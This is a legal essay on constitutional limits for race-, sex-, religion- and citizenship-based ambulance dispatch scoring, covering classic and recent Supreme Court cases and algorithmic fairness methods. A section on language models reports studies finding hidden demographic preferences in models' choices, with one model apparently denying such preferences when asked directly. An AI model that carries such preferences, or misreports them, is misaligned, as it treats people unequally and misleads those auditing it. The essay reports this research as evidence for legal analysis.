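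*Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticizes the Court for supplying no principles for deciding when discrimination against transgender people classifies by sex. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog argued that the Court first discounted the sex classification and then treated it as if it did not exist. Roberts limited his remarks about sex-based language to medicine, which might well include ambulance triage. He also left open whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies to the Constitution at all, while Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it does not. A changed score is therefore strong evidence that a rule classifies, but the Court has not made the counterfactual test the legal definition.

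### Traits used in training or testing

A vendor needs to know callers' race and sex to check whether its software treats groups differently, and collecting this information for an audit doesn't change anyone's score. Law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that the law has never required strict colorblindness. Public and private decision-makers routinely collect demographic information, and the stricter tests apply only after a court finds disparate treatment or a racial classification.

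It is less clear whether using race only in training counts as sorting. In a disparate learning process, the vendor uses race while building the model but not while running it. For example, it might reduce the weight on postcodes until the model's errors are equally large for Black and White callers. The finished software does not take a caller's race as an input, so changing that caller's race would not change the score. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) recommends this as a "Goldilocks" solution that reduces bias while complying with Title VII. A skeptic would reply that if the races recorded in the training data had been different, the vendor would have ended up with different weights, so race did affect everybody's score. The court's choice between these two tests could decide the case.

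The best support for race-aware design comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of large racial disparities, and the Court held that this was intentional discrimination. But it also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that several scholars read this as permission to consider race while designing and testing a system. The chapter also suggests that a government could correct a system already in use if the changes apply only to future decisions. On that view, a county could adjust its dispatch model before launch or between versions, but re-scoring callers who were already waiting would be much riskier.

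*Ricci* interpreted Title VII, so it is only indirect authority on the Constitution. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more pessimistic in their 2020 article *Affirmative Algorithms*, warning that courts might treat many methods of reducing bias as racial classifications under the affirmative action cases. They looked for a justification in the cases on government contracts, which allow some race-conscious remedies when a government can document the discrimination it is correcting. Kim thinks that starting with affirmative action skips a step, since a method that does not classify anyone needs no such justification. A correction that does classify people by race would have to survive strict scrutiny.

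### Proxies

The counterfactual test misses proxies because it holds them fixed. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White 70-year-olds call, all with a gain of 0.30. Eighty of the Black callers and 20 of the White callers live in the mostly Black postcode, where the learned model gives a score of 4.53. The rest live in the mostly White postcode and score 4.74. Changing a caller's race but not their postcode leaves the score the same, so the model passes the test for all 200 callers. Yet the Black callers average 4.57 and the White callers 4.70.

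Removing race from the inputs does not solve this. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that models without access to race can readily find or build substitutes for it. It also argues that a rule against using race may protect such a system, because its owner can say that race could not have affected the result. The chapter cites Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who argue that race correlates with so many other factors that withholding it will not prevent disparities and may make them worse.

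Yang and Dobbie propose including race during training and then neutralizing it. Suppose that, among people of the same race, those in the mostly Black postcode live 0.4 fewer years, and that, among people in the same postcode, Black residents live 0.5 fewer years. A model trained without race combines both effects in its postcode estimate. Since the share of Black callers differs by 60 percentage points between the two postcodes, it predicts a gap of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 years. A model trained with race can separate the two effects. If the vendor then enters the same average value for race for every caller, the predicted gap falls to 0.4 years and the gap in scores falls from 0.21 to 0.12. The vendor has to use race in training to get this result, even though no caller's own race affects the score.

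A proxy can also be so close to a trait that a court treats the two as the same. Hawaii once let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of an agency that managed benefits for them, and defined Hawaiians as descendants of the people who lived on the islands in 1778. Harold Rice, a White rancher whose family had lived there for generations, sued, and in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled for him. It held that "ancestry can be a proxy for race" and that Hawaii had used it as one. The case concerned the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial limits on voting, but the same reasoning would apply if a dispatch statute ranked callers by their grandparents' birthplace.

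In *Skrmetti*, Roberts likewise warned that a state cannot avoid the Equal Protection Clause by writing a law in abstract terms. Virginia's criminal ban on interracial marriage would still have classified by race, he wrote, if it had prohibited "any person" from marrying someone of a different race.

Postcodes are a much looser substitute for race than Hawaii's definition, and nobody chose them to pick out Black callers. If officials had done so, the challenger could argue that the neutral rule hid a racial one, but would have to prove that officials had that purpose.

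The learned model could contain closer proxies for sex. Since men die younger, it might learn to lower the score of anyone whose records show a prostate examination. In her *Skrmetti* dissent, Sotomayor worried that the majority's reasoning would allow a state to deny health insurance to everyone who has menstruated or may someday. Roberts answered that such a law would regulate a class of people, not a class of treatments, and that his analysis did not address it. Penalizing a prostate examination would raise much the same problem, and no court has ruled on it.

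### Preferences nobody wrote

Suppose the county stops using formulas and instead asks a general-purpose language model which of two callers should go first. Nobody sets a weight for race or nationality in such a model, but its answers may still depend on these traits.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these hidden weights. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly made models choose between two of them by answering only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first. Across 18 open and 5 proprietary models, the larger ones gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

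To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose utility equals that of one person from another. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, then saving one Japanese person is worth as much as saving ten Americans, because ln(10) is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the estimated rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Its answers also put Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

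The blogger arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, ran the same experiment on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. When asked about saving people from terminal illness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave answers that implied White lives were worth an eighth as much as Black lives, and GPT-5's answers implied they were worth a twentieth as much as other lives. Every model favored women over men except xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which was close to equal on both race and sex. But the numbers depended heavily on the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers implied about half the value for White people when the question was about years of healthy life, a much smaller gap than with terminal illness. GPT-5 was nearly equal across countries when the question was about deaths. Arctotherium could not afford to let the models reason before answering.

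Wording also has a large effect. One critic reran the GPT-4o experiment and found that the model valued one Japanese life at about six American lives. When the critic rewrote the options to also say who would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The original wording has the model choose which state of the world it prefers, so it might treat the options as two pieces of news instead of a decision about whom to save. The study's lead researcher replied that the original wording already described people "who would otherwise die", and that the results were stable across several phrasings. The researcher also accepted that a model has no single fixed set of values, and reported that rates moved much closer to one when models could reason first. These results are good evidence that quick forced choices follow a pattern, but they are a poor guide to how strong that pattern would be in a dispatch center.

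Experiments with realistic tasks are more useful here. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the counterfactual test to 11 language models in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin, with the calls in each pair differing only in one cue, such as a suspect's Islamic dress, a person's sex or the words "Black man". The prompt told the models to consider only the incident and assign each call one of five priority levels. Across 19,800 responses, the cue moved the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level for violent emergencies in progress and 0.207 for ambiguous calls.

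The direction of the shift also varied. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.385 of a level but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. These were police calls about suspects, whereas an ambulance service ranks patients. Still, the results suggest that hidden preferences would matter most in close cases.

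Models favor different groups in other tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave models real mortgage applications and changed only the signals of race. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, the reverse of what the exchange rates for lives would suggest. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more likely to say yes to younger people, women and people with an African-American background when the request stated those traits. A county could not safely use any one of these studies to predict whom its own model would favor.

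An audit that states the trait outright may also miss part of the problem. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas either named the race and gender of the people involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. When the model had to infer identity, decisions against the person described rose by 4.4 percentage points, while decisions in the person's favor rose by only 0.9. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved the other way. An ambulance service is seldom told a patient's race, but it does hear names, accents and addresses, so its auditors should vary those too.

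Differences in how a model treats people are not always prejudice. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models recommend different compensation for a one-hour delay depending on the country, and notes that wages and living costs could justify some of the variation.

### Whether the state adopts the model's preferences

Suppose an audit shows that a county's language model gives White callers slightly lower priority in close cases. Changing the caller's race changes the result, as it does under the race-table rule, but no official chose to rank people by race.

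The caller's best argument is that the county makes the decision. If a human dispatcher sent ambulances to Black callers first, the county could not excuse that by producing a neutral handbook. The test in *Skrmetti* is whether a law's application depends on the trait, and here it does. Hellman's later article, *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, offers some support because it treats equal protection as two separate bans, one on race-based differential treatment and one on government intending harm. On that account, a county could violate the first without any bad purpose.

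The county would answer that the dispatcher in this comparison knows what they are doing, while a model has no intent that a court can examine. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* raises the question of whose intent should count, which could be that of the people whose decisions produced the training data, the developers who chose it, or the users. The chapter also notes that, under current doctrine, officials who know about an unequal effect have not necessarily intended it. Roberts was also interpreting lines a legislature had drawn. If a classification requires a person to draw the line, the county has only a neutral system with unequal results, and the caller must prove intent.

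The county's defense is strongest if it bought an ordinary model, tested it and found no preference. The defense is weaker if officials learn of the preference and keep the model because they like the result, since that would be evidence of intent. A contract that reserves the right to test for bias, as the federal government's new AI clause does, also makes it harder for officials to say they could not have known.

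Requiring a model would expose the state to more legal risk than buying one. If a statute required every ambulance company to follow one named model's rankings, the caller could rely on *Moose Lodge*, where a neutral regulation put the state's penalties behind a private club's racist bylaws. The club had written bylaws, but a model's preference may reverse when the prompt changes or disappear in the next version, so a published exchange rate would be weak evidence in court. The caller would have stronger evidence from running paired calls through the software the state requires, with the prompts dispatchers use.

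## Race and strict scrutiny

If a caller proves that a state's dispatch rule sorts people by race, the state must justify the rule under strict scrutiny. The caller does not have to show that officials meant any harm, and it doesn't matter which race the rule favors. The race-table rule gives Black callers lower scores than White callers at age 70 and slightly higher scores at age 80, and a court would apply strict scrutiny at both ages.

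Strict scrutiny requires the state to prove two things, and governments seldom prove both. The state must have a compelling interest, meaning a purpose important enough to excuse sorting people by race. Its use of race must also be narrowly tailored, meaning that the rule fits the purpose closely and that no race-neutral rule would work about as well.

### Interests that count as compelling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It wrote that, outside university admissions, its precedents had accepted only two interests as compelling: avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The Court found the universities' aims, including training future leaders and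 preparing engaged citizens, too hard to measure, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023). A judge cannot determine when a university has trained enough leaders, as one could determine when a prison riot has ended.

The Court added that a program may not use race as a negative or a stereotype, and that it must end at some point. Harvard had argued that race only helped applicants. The majority replied that places are limited, so a plus for some applicants is a minus for others. The same is true when two callers need the only available ambulance. The Court also refused to accept regular reviews in place of an end date.

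The Court returned to the list of compelling interests in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge held that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a second majority-Black district. Another group of voters then sued because the new map sorted them by race, and the Court struck it down, 6–3. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that complying with the Act can be a compelling interest, which the Court had assumed for 30 years without deciding. But he read the relevant section to apply only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. On that reading, the Act had not required a second district, so complying with it could not justify Louisiana's use of race.

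Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had gutted the statute while claiming only to update it. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the ruling kills off the Voting Rights Act. It also notes that Louisiana stopped defending its own map when the Court heard the case a second time.

Alito accepted that Louisiana had acted reasonably, since a court would probably have imposed a similar map if the state had refused to draw one, but the state still lost. A legislature that requires race-conscious code because it has misread a civil-rights law could therefore lose in court too, even if a judge misread the law first. The Court also confirmed that any role for race in a government decision triggers strict scrutiny, except in drawing electoral districts, where race must be the main consideration. Giving race even a small weight in a dispatch formula would therefore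 trigger strict scrutiny.

### Twenty points for race

*Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a scoring algorithm. The University of Michigan received so many applications that it scored them on a 150-point index. Applicants with 100 points or more got in, and those with 75 to 89 usually had to wait for a decision. Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants automatically received 20 points, while extraordinary artistic talent earned at most five. An applicant with 80 points from everything else would get in if she was Black and usually have to wait if she was White.

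In 2003 the Court still accepted diversity as a compelling interest for universities, and it upheld the admissions system at Michigan's law school, where staff considered race while reading each file as a whole. On the same day it struck down the university's undergraduate admissions index, which awarded points for race, as not narrowly tailored. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the university awarded the points without considering what a particular applicant would contribute, and that they decided the outcome for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant.

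Michigan made two arguments that a state would probably repeat to defend race-based dispatch software. It said it had too many applications to consider individually, and the Court answered that administrative difficulty does not make an unconstitutional system lawful. An ambulance service has a stronger argument because it has seconds rather than months to decide, but a shortage of time is also a reason to leave race out. Michigan also argued that counselors could flag unusual files for a committee. The Court gave this little weight because the review was rare and came after the points were assigned. A dispatcher's power to override a race-based score would probably not make the score lawful either.

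Michigan published its weights, which made the case against it easy to prove. Justice David Souter complained in dissent that the ruling would reward universities that hid what they were doing. The same problem arises with AI, because a race term in a short formula is much easier to find than a hidden preference in a language model. But a state could not escape *Gratz* by telling a language model to consider race "as one factor among many", because that would resemble the law school's method, which the Court effectively rejected in the Harvard case.

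### Race and the order of a queue

Congress set aside nearly $29 billion in 2021 for restaurants that had lost business in the pandemic. The Small Business Administration was to pay them in the order they applied, but for the first 21 days it paid only restaurants at least 51% owned by women, veterans or "socially and economically disadvantaged" people. The agency presumed social disadvantage for Black, Hispanic, Native American and some Asian applicants, and everyone else had to prove it. Antonio Vitolo, who is White, and his wife, who is Hispanic, each owned half of a restaurant, so it missed the threshold by one percentage point.

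In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Antonio Vitolo, a restaurant owner who challenged the Small Business Administration's use of race and sex to prioritize pandemic relief grants. The agency had not declared his restaurant ineligible, but the money could run out before his turn came, and the judges treated a worse place in the queue as an injury in itself. They ordered the agency to fund his application, if it qualified, before any filed later. A dispatch score only orders a queue, so this is the most useful precedent for a caller challenging one.

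The government had pointed out that 41% of Black-owned and 32% of Hispanic-owned small businesses failed in the pandemic, compared with 22% of White-owned ones. Judge Amul Thapar answered that gaps across a whole economy have too many possible causes to prove discrimination, although an extreme gap in one decision-maker's choices might. He also found simple race-neutral alternatives, such as giving priority to owners who had failed to get credit or whom earlier relief programs had missed. The agency's racial categories also fit the problem badly, since they included people with origins in Pakistan but not Afghanistan.

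Judge Bernice Donald dissented. She considered the challenged measure a brief, carefully limited response to an emergency, and she thought the majority had reasoned as if centuries of discrimination had no lasting effects.

New York used race to ration new COVID-19 drugs when they were scarce in December 2021. Its health department told doctors to sort eligible patients into five risk groups by age, vaccination status and risk factors. Patients with more risk factors generally went first, and doctors were to count being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor. The department explained that "longstanding systemic health and social inequities" had raised these patients' risk of severe illness and death. Erin Kandel (2022), a lawyer for the state, defended counting race and ethnicity as a known, independent risk factor.

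The courts never decided whether the guidance was lawful. In *Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), Judge Mae D'Agostino dismissed a suit by a White law professor because he might never catch COVID-19 during a drug shortage. Another judge dismissed a similar suit by two New York City residents. In *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both dismissals. It counted nine events that would have to happen before any of the men was denied a drug because of his race, including a doctor's decision to follow the guidance. The judges stressed that they had not considered the merits, though one of them, José Cabranes, added that such guidance might raise "portentous legal issues".

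The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2023, the day after its Harvard ruling. Alito wrote that there would be a very strong case for prompt review if a government again rationed medical care by race. Georgetown Law's litigation tracking page, *Roberts et al v. Bassett et al*, instead warns that officials who cannot adopt such policies will find it harder to narrow gaps in health. A dispatch law would be easier to challenge than New York's guidance, because the score would determine the ambulance dispatch without a doctor's judgment.

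### The kidney formula

New York argued in its defense that race helps to predict who will become seriously ill. Kidney medicine had relied on a similar argument for two decades. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that comes from muscle, and use a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind these formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. Researchers therefore multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21 in a 1999 formula and by 1.16 in its 2009 successor. Some attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak.

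The 2009 formula's multiplier made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier by raising their estimated kidney function. Time on the transplant waiting list strongly affects who gets a kidney, and patients not yet on dialysis could begin earning it once their estimate fell to 20. A White patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 qualified, but the formula raised a Black patient's 18 to 20.9. The Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.

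In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new formula that leaves race out. The national transplant network barred race-based formulas in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to search their lists for Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed. By March 2024, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of more than 14,000 patients by an average of about two years.

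Removing race from the formula did not make its estimates of kidney function accurate for everyone. The 2009 formula, which included race, gave estimates about 4 points too high for Black patients and nearly right for others. The new one gives estimates about 4 points too low for Black patients and 4 too high for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives better estimates for both groups without using race.

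The network changed the formula without a court order, but its repair of the waiting list is a good model of what a court would want from a racial remedy. Only Black patients received extra time, but the network knew which rule had delayed them, hospitals could calculate each patient's loss from old laboratory results, and the repair had a natural end. A challenger could still object that no court had found the old formula unlawful, since the remedial interest covers only discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

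### The race-table rule

A state defending the race-table rule would probably say that it wants to save as many years of life as possible and that separate tables predict those years more accurately. Saving lives is important, and the state might compare its rule to the prison cases, where the Court has recognized human safety as a compelling interest. But prison officials who separate inmates by race are trying to prevent violence between them, while race tables don't make anyone safer and only change which of two people in danger waits.

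Narrow tailoring would be an even bigger problem. Suppose a Black caller with a gain of 0.31 and a White caller with a gain of 0.30 are both 70. Under the age-only rule they score 4.96 and 4.80, so the Black caller goes first. Under the race-table rule they score 4.68 and 4.74, so the ambulance goes to the White caller, whose gain is slightly smaller. The state can expect this change to save an extra 0.06 years of life, about three weeks.

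The software could get better predictions from race-neutral information, such as whether a caller has heart failure. The race table gives every 70-year-old Black caller the same 15.1 years, whatever their health, which looks much like the stereotyping the Court condemned in the Harvard case. A lower score is a negative for the person who gets it. The rule also has no end date, and a court would almost certainly strike it down.

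The state would do no better if it instead added 0.21 to every 70-year-old Black caller's score to cancel the gap with White callers. Past discrimination may well have contributed to the gap in life expectancy, but the Court doesn't accept undoing the effects of societal discrimination in general as a compelling interest.

### Correcting a biased model

The law is harder to apply when a state uses race to correct an error in the software. Suppose an audit finds that a dispatch model underestimates how much an ambulance would help Black callers because it was trained on records in which crews described Black patients' symptoms less fully. When the true gain averages 0.30 for both groups, the model predicts an average of 0.30 for White callers and 0.24 for Black callers. For callers aged 70, it multiplies the predicted gain by 16.0 remaining years regardless of race, so White callers average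 a score of 4.80 and Black callers 3.84. The legislature then orders the vendor to multiply Black callers' predicted gains by 1.25, which raises their average score to 4.80.

Supporters would say that the multiplier corrects a measurement error and is not a racial preference. A White caller loses only an advantage that came from the error, whereas an admissions preference could cost an applicant a place that their better grades would have won. They would add that the correction ends when a later audit finds no gap, because the multiplier then falls to 1. Without the correction, the state would knowingly keep sending help later to Black callers than to White callers with the same need.

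Opponents would first apply the counterfactual test. If the model predicts a gain of 0.24 for a caller, changing that caller's race from Black to White lowers the score from 4.80 to 3.84, so the rule classifies by race. The rule also introduces new errors. It raises the score from 4.80 to 6.00 for a Black caller whose symptoms the crew recorded fully and for whom the model correctly predicted a gain of 0.30, and it doesn't help a White caller with badly kept records.

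The best argument against the dispatch correction is that almost any use of race can be defended as measurement. Researchers added the race multiplier to kidney function estimates to make them more accurate, New York said that race predicted severe illness, and race-based mortality tables predict average lifespans better than a single table does. If accuracy were enough to justify using race, all three would be lawful. A court that wanted to uphold the dispatch correction would need another way to distinguish it, most obviously that the state is repairing a wrong.

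A state that required AI systems to use race as a remedy would have to satisfy *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the leading case on what a government must prove before it does so. Richmond, Virginia, required its main contractors to pass at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. Half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of its main construction contracts. The Supreme Court struck the plan down. It held that Richmond should have compared the contracts with the number of qualified minority firms, not with the population. The city also had no evidence that it had ever discriminated against some of the groups it included, such as Aleuts, and it had hardly considered race-neutral help for small firms. The Court later required a "strong basis in evidence" that a racial remedy is necessary.

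A good audit would satisfy part of *Croson* better than Richmond's figures did, because it compares callers with the same medical need. It also concerns one system's decisions, which Thapar distinguished from gaps across an economy. But the audit would show only an error, and the state must show discrimination. In *Vitolo*, Thapar required evidence that past discrimination was intentional and that the government took part, at least passively, so careless record-keeping would not be enough. The state would have a much better case if it could trace the bad records to deliberate conduct, such as an ambulance district sending fewer crews to Black neighborhoods for years.

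Even then, the federal government might object that the remedy covers the wrong people. Evanston, Illinois, offers $25,000 to Black people who lived in the city as adults between 1919 and 1969, and to their descendants, to make up for housing discrimination. The Justice Department's *United States' Motion to Intervene* (2026), which relies on *Callais*, argues that the program is too broad because recipients need not show that the city discriminated against them or their families, and too narrow because it excludes people of other races against whom the city did discriminate. The department could raise both objections to a multiplier for every Black caller.

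The state might instead argue that it needs the correction to comply with federal civil-rights law, as Louisiana argued about its map. After *Callais*, that would work only if the law really required the correction, and probably only if the law targeted intentional discrimination, not unintended disparities like those Colorado's original AI law covered. The Court also held in *Callais* that plaintiffs cannot use race to draw the sample maps they offer to show that a fairer map was possible. Judges who took the same approach to software might ignore a fairer model if its designer could build it only by using race.

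Narrow tailoring would probably decide the case, because many such errors have race-neutral fixes. The vendor could drop the inputs that crews recorded unevenly, have call-takers ask everyone the same questions, or retrain the model on better records. If one of these closed the gap, the multiplier would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful. If all of them failed, the state would have its best argument for using race, but it would probably still lose without proof of past discrimination. A safer statute would require vendors to measure errors by race and fix them with changes that apply to every caller. Such a law might avoid strict scrutiny, although courts have not settled whether using race to train a model counts as a classification.

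### Religion and citizenship status

Strict scrutiny also applies when government singles out a religion, mainly through the First Amendment. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's bans on animal sacrifice because the city had aimed them at followers of Santería. A dispatch rule that lowered the scores of Jehovah's Witnesses because many refuse blood transfusions, and so gain less from rapid transport, would almost certainly fail. Software that asked every bleeding patient whether they would accept a transfusion would be neutral. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral rule that applies to everyone usually survives even if it burdens some believers more. Such a rule is easier to challenge if officials can grant exceptions at their discretion. Federal and some state statutes also give believers stronger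 rights than the Constitution does.

Courts review rules based on citizenship differently depending on which government wrote them. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Court applied strict scrutiny to states that denied welfare benefits to lawful immigrants, so a state formula that deducted points from green-card holders would very likely fail. Congress has far more freedom because it controls immigration. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Court upheld a federal rule that kept many immigrants out of part of Medicare until they had lived in the country for five years, so the same deduction in a federal statute would have a much better chance. A federal agency that added the deduction without direction from Congress or the president would have a weaker case, since the Court ruled in 1976 that the Civil Service Commission could not bar noncitizens from most federal jobs on its own authority.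 People without legal status get less protection than lawful residents, but in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) the Court still stopped Texas from denying their children a free public education.

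## Sex and intermediate scrutiny

Courts give a state more room to sort callers by sex than by race. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the sorting is substantially related to an important objective, but it need not show that no sex-neutral rule would work about as well. Governments have still often lost when they used sex as a proxy for something they could have checked directly.

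### A tie-breaker in Idaho

Richard Reed died in Idaho in 1967 without a will, leaving an estate worth less than $1,000. His separated parents, Sally and Cecil Reed, each applied to manage it. State law put both parents in the same class of possible administrators and provided that, within a class, "males must be preferred to females". The probate judge appointed Cecil and gave no sign of having compared the two.

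An Idaho statute ranked applicants to administer an estate by class and preferred men over women within the same class, a rule that a program could carry out exactly. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the preference as a reasonable way to avoid a hearing. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that reducing the work of probate courts was a legitimate aim, but he wrote that a mandatory preference for either sex, adopted merely to avoid a hearing on the merits, was arbitrary. This was the first time the Court struck down a law under the Equal Protection Clause for discriminating against women.

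Like Idaho's law, the sex-table rule breaks ties by sex, though it favors women. But women do live longer on average, while Idaho offered no evidence that men managed estates better.

### When the average is accurate

Oklahoma banned the sale of weak beer (3.2% alcohol) to men under 21 and women under 18, and defended the difference with accurate arrest figures. Police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence, compared with 0.18% of women the same age.

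In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court set out the test that courts now call intermediate scrutiny, and Oklahoma's law failed it. Justice William Brennan agreed that traffic safety was important, but he called the link between being male and driving drunk "unduly tenuous". The same problem is common in prediction software. A learning algorithm would treat sex as a strong predictor because the young men's drunk-driving arrest rate was 11 times the women's, yet 98% of the young men had no such arrest. Brennan added that the Court had already rejected sex as a stand-in for other traits even where the link was much closer.

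He also doubted the data, because police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home, so the stereotype behind the law could have shaped the statistics used to defend it. He warned that if statistics alone could justify such laws, a state could set drinking rules by religion or ethnicity, since studies had found differences between those groups too.

Craig turned 21 before the decision, which ended his claim. The case continued because Carolyn Whitener, a beer vendor, could assert the rights of the young men she had to turn away. A software vendor could cite *Craig* to argue that it may assert the rights of male callers.

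Twenty years later, the Court went further in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). The Virginia Military Institute, a public college, admitted only men and trained them with a harsh "adversative" method. Virginia argued that most women would not thrive there, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was willing to assume this was true. She wrote that the state still needed an "exceedingly persuasive justification", and that estimates of what suits most women could not justify excluding women "outside the average description". Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that no precedent required a sex-based rule to hold true in every case.

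The Court applied the same reasoning to citizenship in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). An unmarried American mother could pass citizenship to a child born abroad if she had lived in the United States for one year, but an unmarried father needed up to ten. Luis Morales-Santana's father had missed the requirement by 20 days. The Court found that the difference rested on overbroad generalizations about mothers and fathers. It applied the longer period, by then five years, to mothers in future cases rather than shortening the period for fathers, so Morales-Santana did not gain citizenship.

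A court that struck the sex-specific tables from the dispatch law would also have to choose a replacement. The natural choice is the single table for the whole population, which would raise the 70-year-old man's score from 4.47 to 4.80 and lower the 70-year-old woman's from 5.07 to 4.80.

Governments have won when they could point to a physical difference between the sexes. In *Michael M. v. Superior Court* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that punished only males for sex with a girl under 18, largely because only girls can become pregnant. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), it upheld a rule that required unmarried fathers, but not mothers, to formally establish parenthood before a child born abroad could become a citizen. A mother's presence at the birth proves the relationship, and a father could meet the requirement with an oath.

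The Court's most recent ruling on sex-based laws that rely on accurate averages concerned school sports. West Virginia and Idaho, like 25 other states, limit girls' and women's teams to people who were female at birth. B. P. J., a transgender girl in West Virginia, had taken puberty blockers and hormones and never gone through male puberty. She accepted that the state could keep most males off girls' teams, but argued that its reasons of safety and fair competition did not apply to girls like her.

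In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that this would make no constitutional difference even if it were true. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a sex classification needs a substantial relationship to the state's interests in general, and that a state doesn't have to exempt individuals or small groups that the generalization doesn't fit. But he added that the relationship may be too weak if the state's interests do not apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people covered.

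Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had adopted arguments the Court rejected in *Virginia*, including Scalia's. She quoted the law professor Mary Anne Case, who found that almost all the sex-based laws the Court struck down from the mid-1970s to 2000 were "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". Sotomayor would have let a state rely on an average, but would have examined whether it had needlessly refused exceptions for an identifiable group. Kavanaugh replied that this amounted to strict scrutiny.

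The majority cited *Virginia* but stated the test without the phrase "exceedingly persuasive justification", which only the dissent used. Lawyers defending sex-based software will probably argue that the test has become easier to pass. Their opponents can answer that Kavanaugh repeatedly tied his reasoning to sports. He contrasted sports with ordinary jobs and schooling, where he said equal protection often requires governments to disregard a person's sex.

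### The pension cases

The closest precedents on life expectancy come from Title VII, the federal job discrimination statute, not from the Constitution. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to men and women with the same salary and length of service. Because women lived longer on average, it expected to pay each retired woman more in total, so it required female employees to contribute 14.84% more than men with the same salary.

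In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Title VII barred an employer from requiring women to pay more than men into a pension plan because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the mortality figures. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the statute protects individuals, and that many women in the plan would die sooner than the average man, after paying extra for years of benefits they would never receive. He considered it sufficient that a woman would have kept more of her pay if she had been a man. He noted that life expectancy also differs by race, but that Title VII could not reasonably be read to allow smaller paychecks for one race.

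The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women. Stevens answered that every insurance pool contains subsidies, because healthy members help pay for unhealthy ones, and that only habit made a subsidy from men to women look less fair. Burger, in dissent, thought that Congress had not meant to outlaw a sound and long-established actuarial practice. The Court ruled for the women but refused to order refunds, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have believed that the practice was legal.

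Stevens also remarked that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy whatever pension the open market offered. Arizona tried something similar. It chose several private companies to offer retirement plans to state employees and let employees decide where to invest part of their pay. Employees could take a lump sum, payments for a fixed period or a monthly income for life. Every company used sex-based tables for the lifetime option, so a woman who had saved as much as a man received a smaller monthly check. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, stood to receive about $320 a month at 65, compared with about $354 for a man with the same savings.

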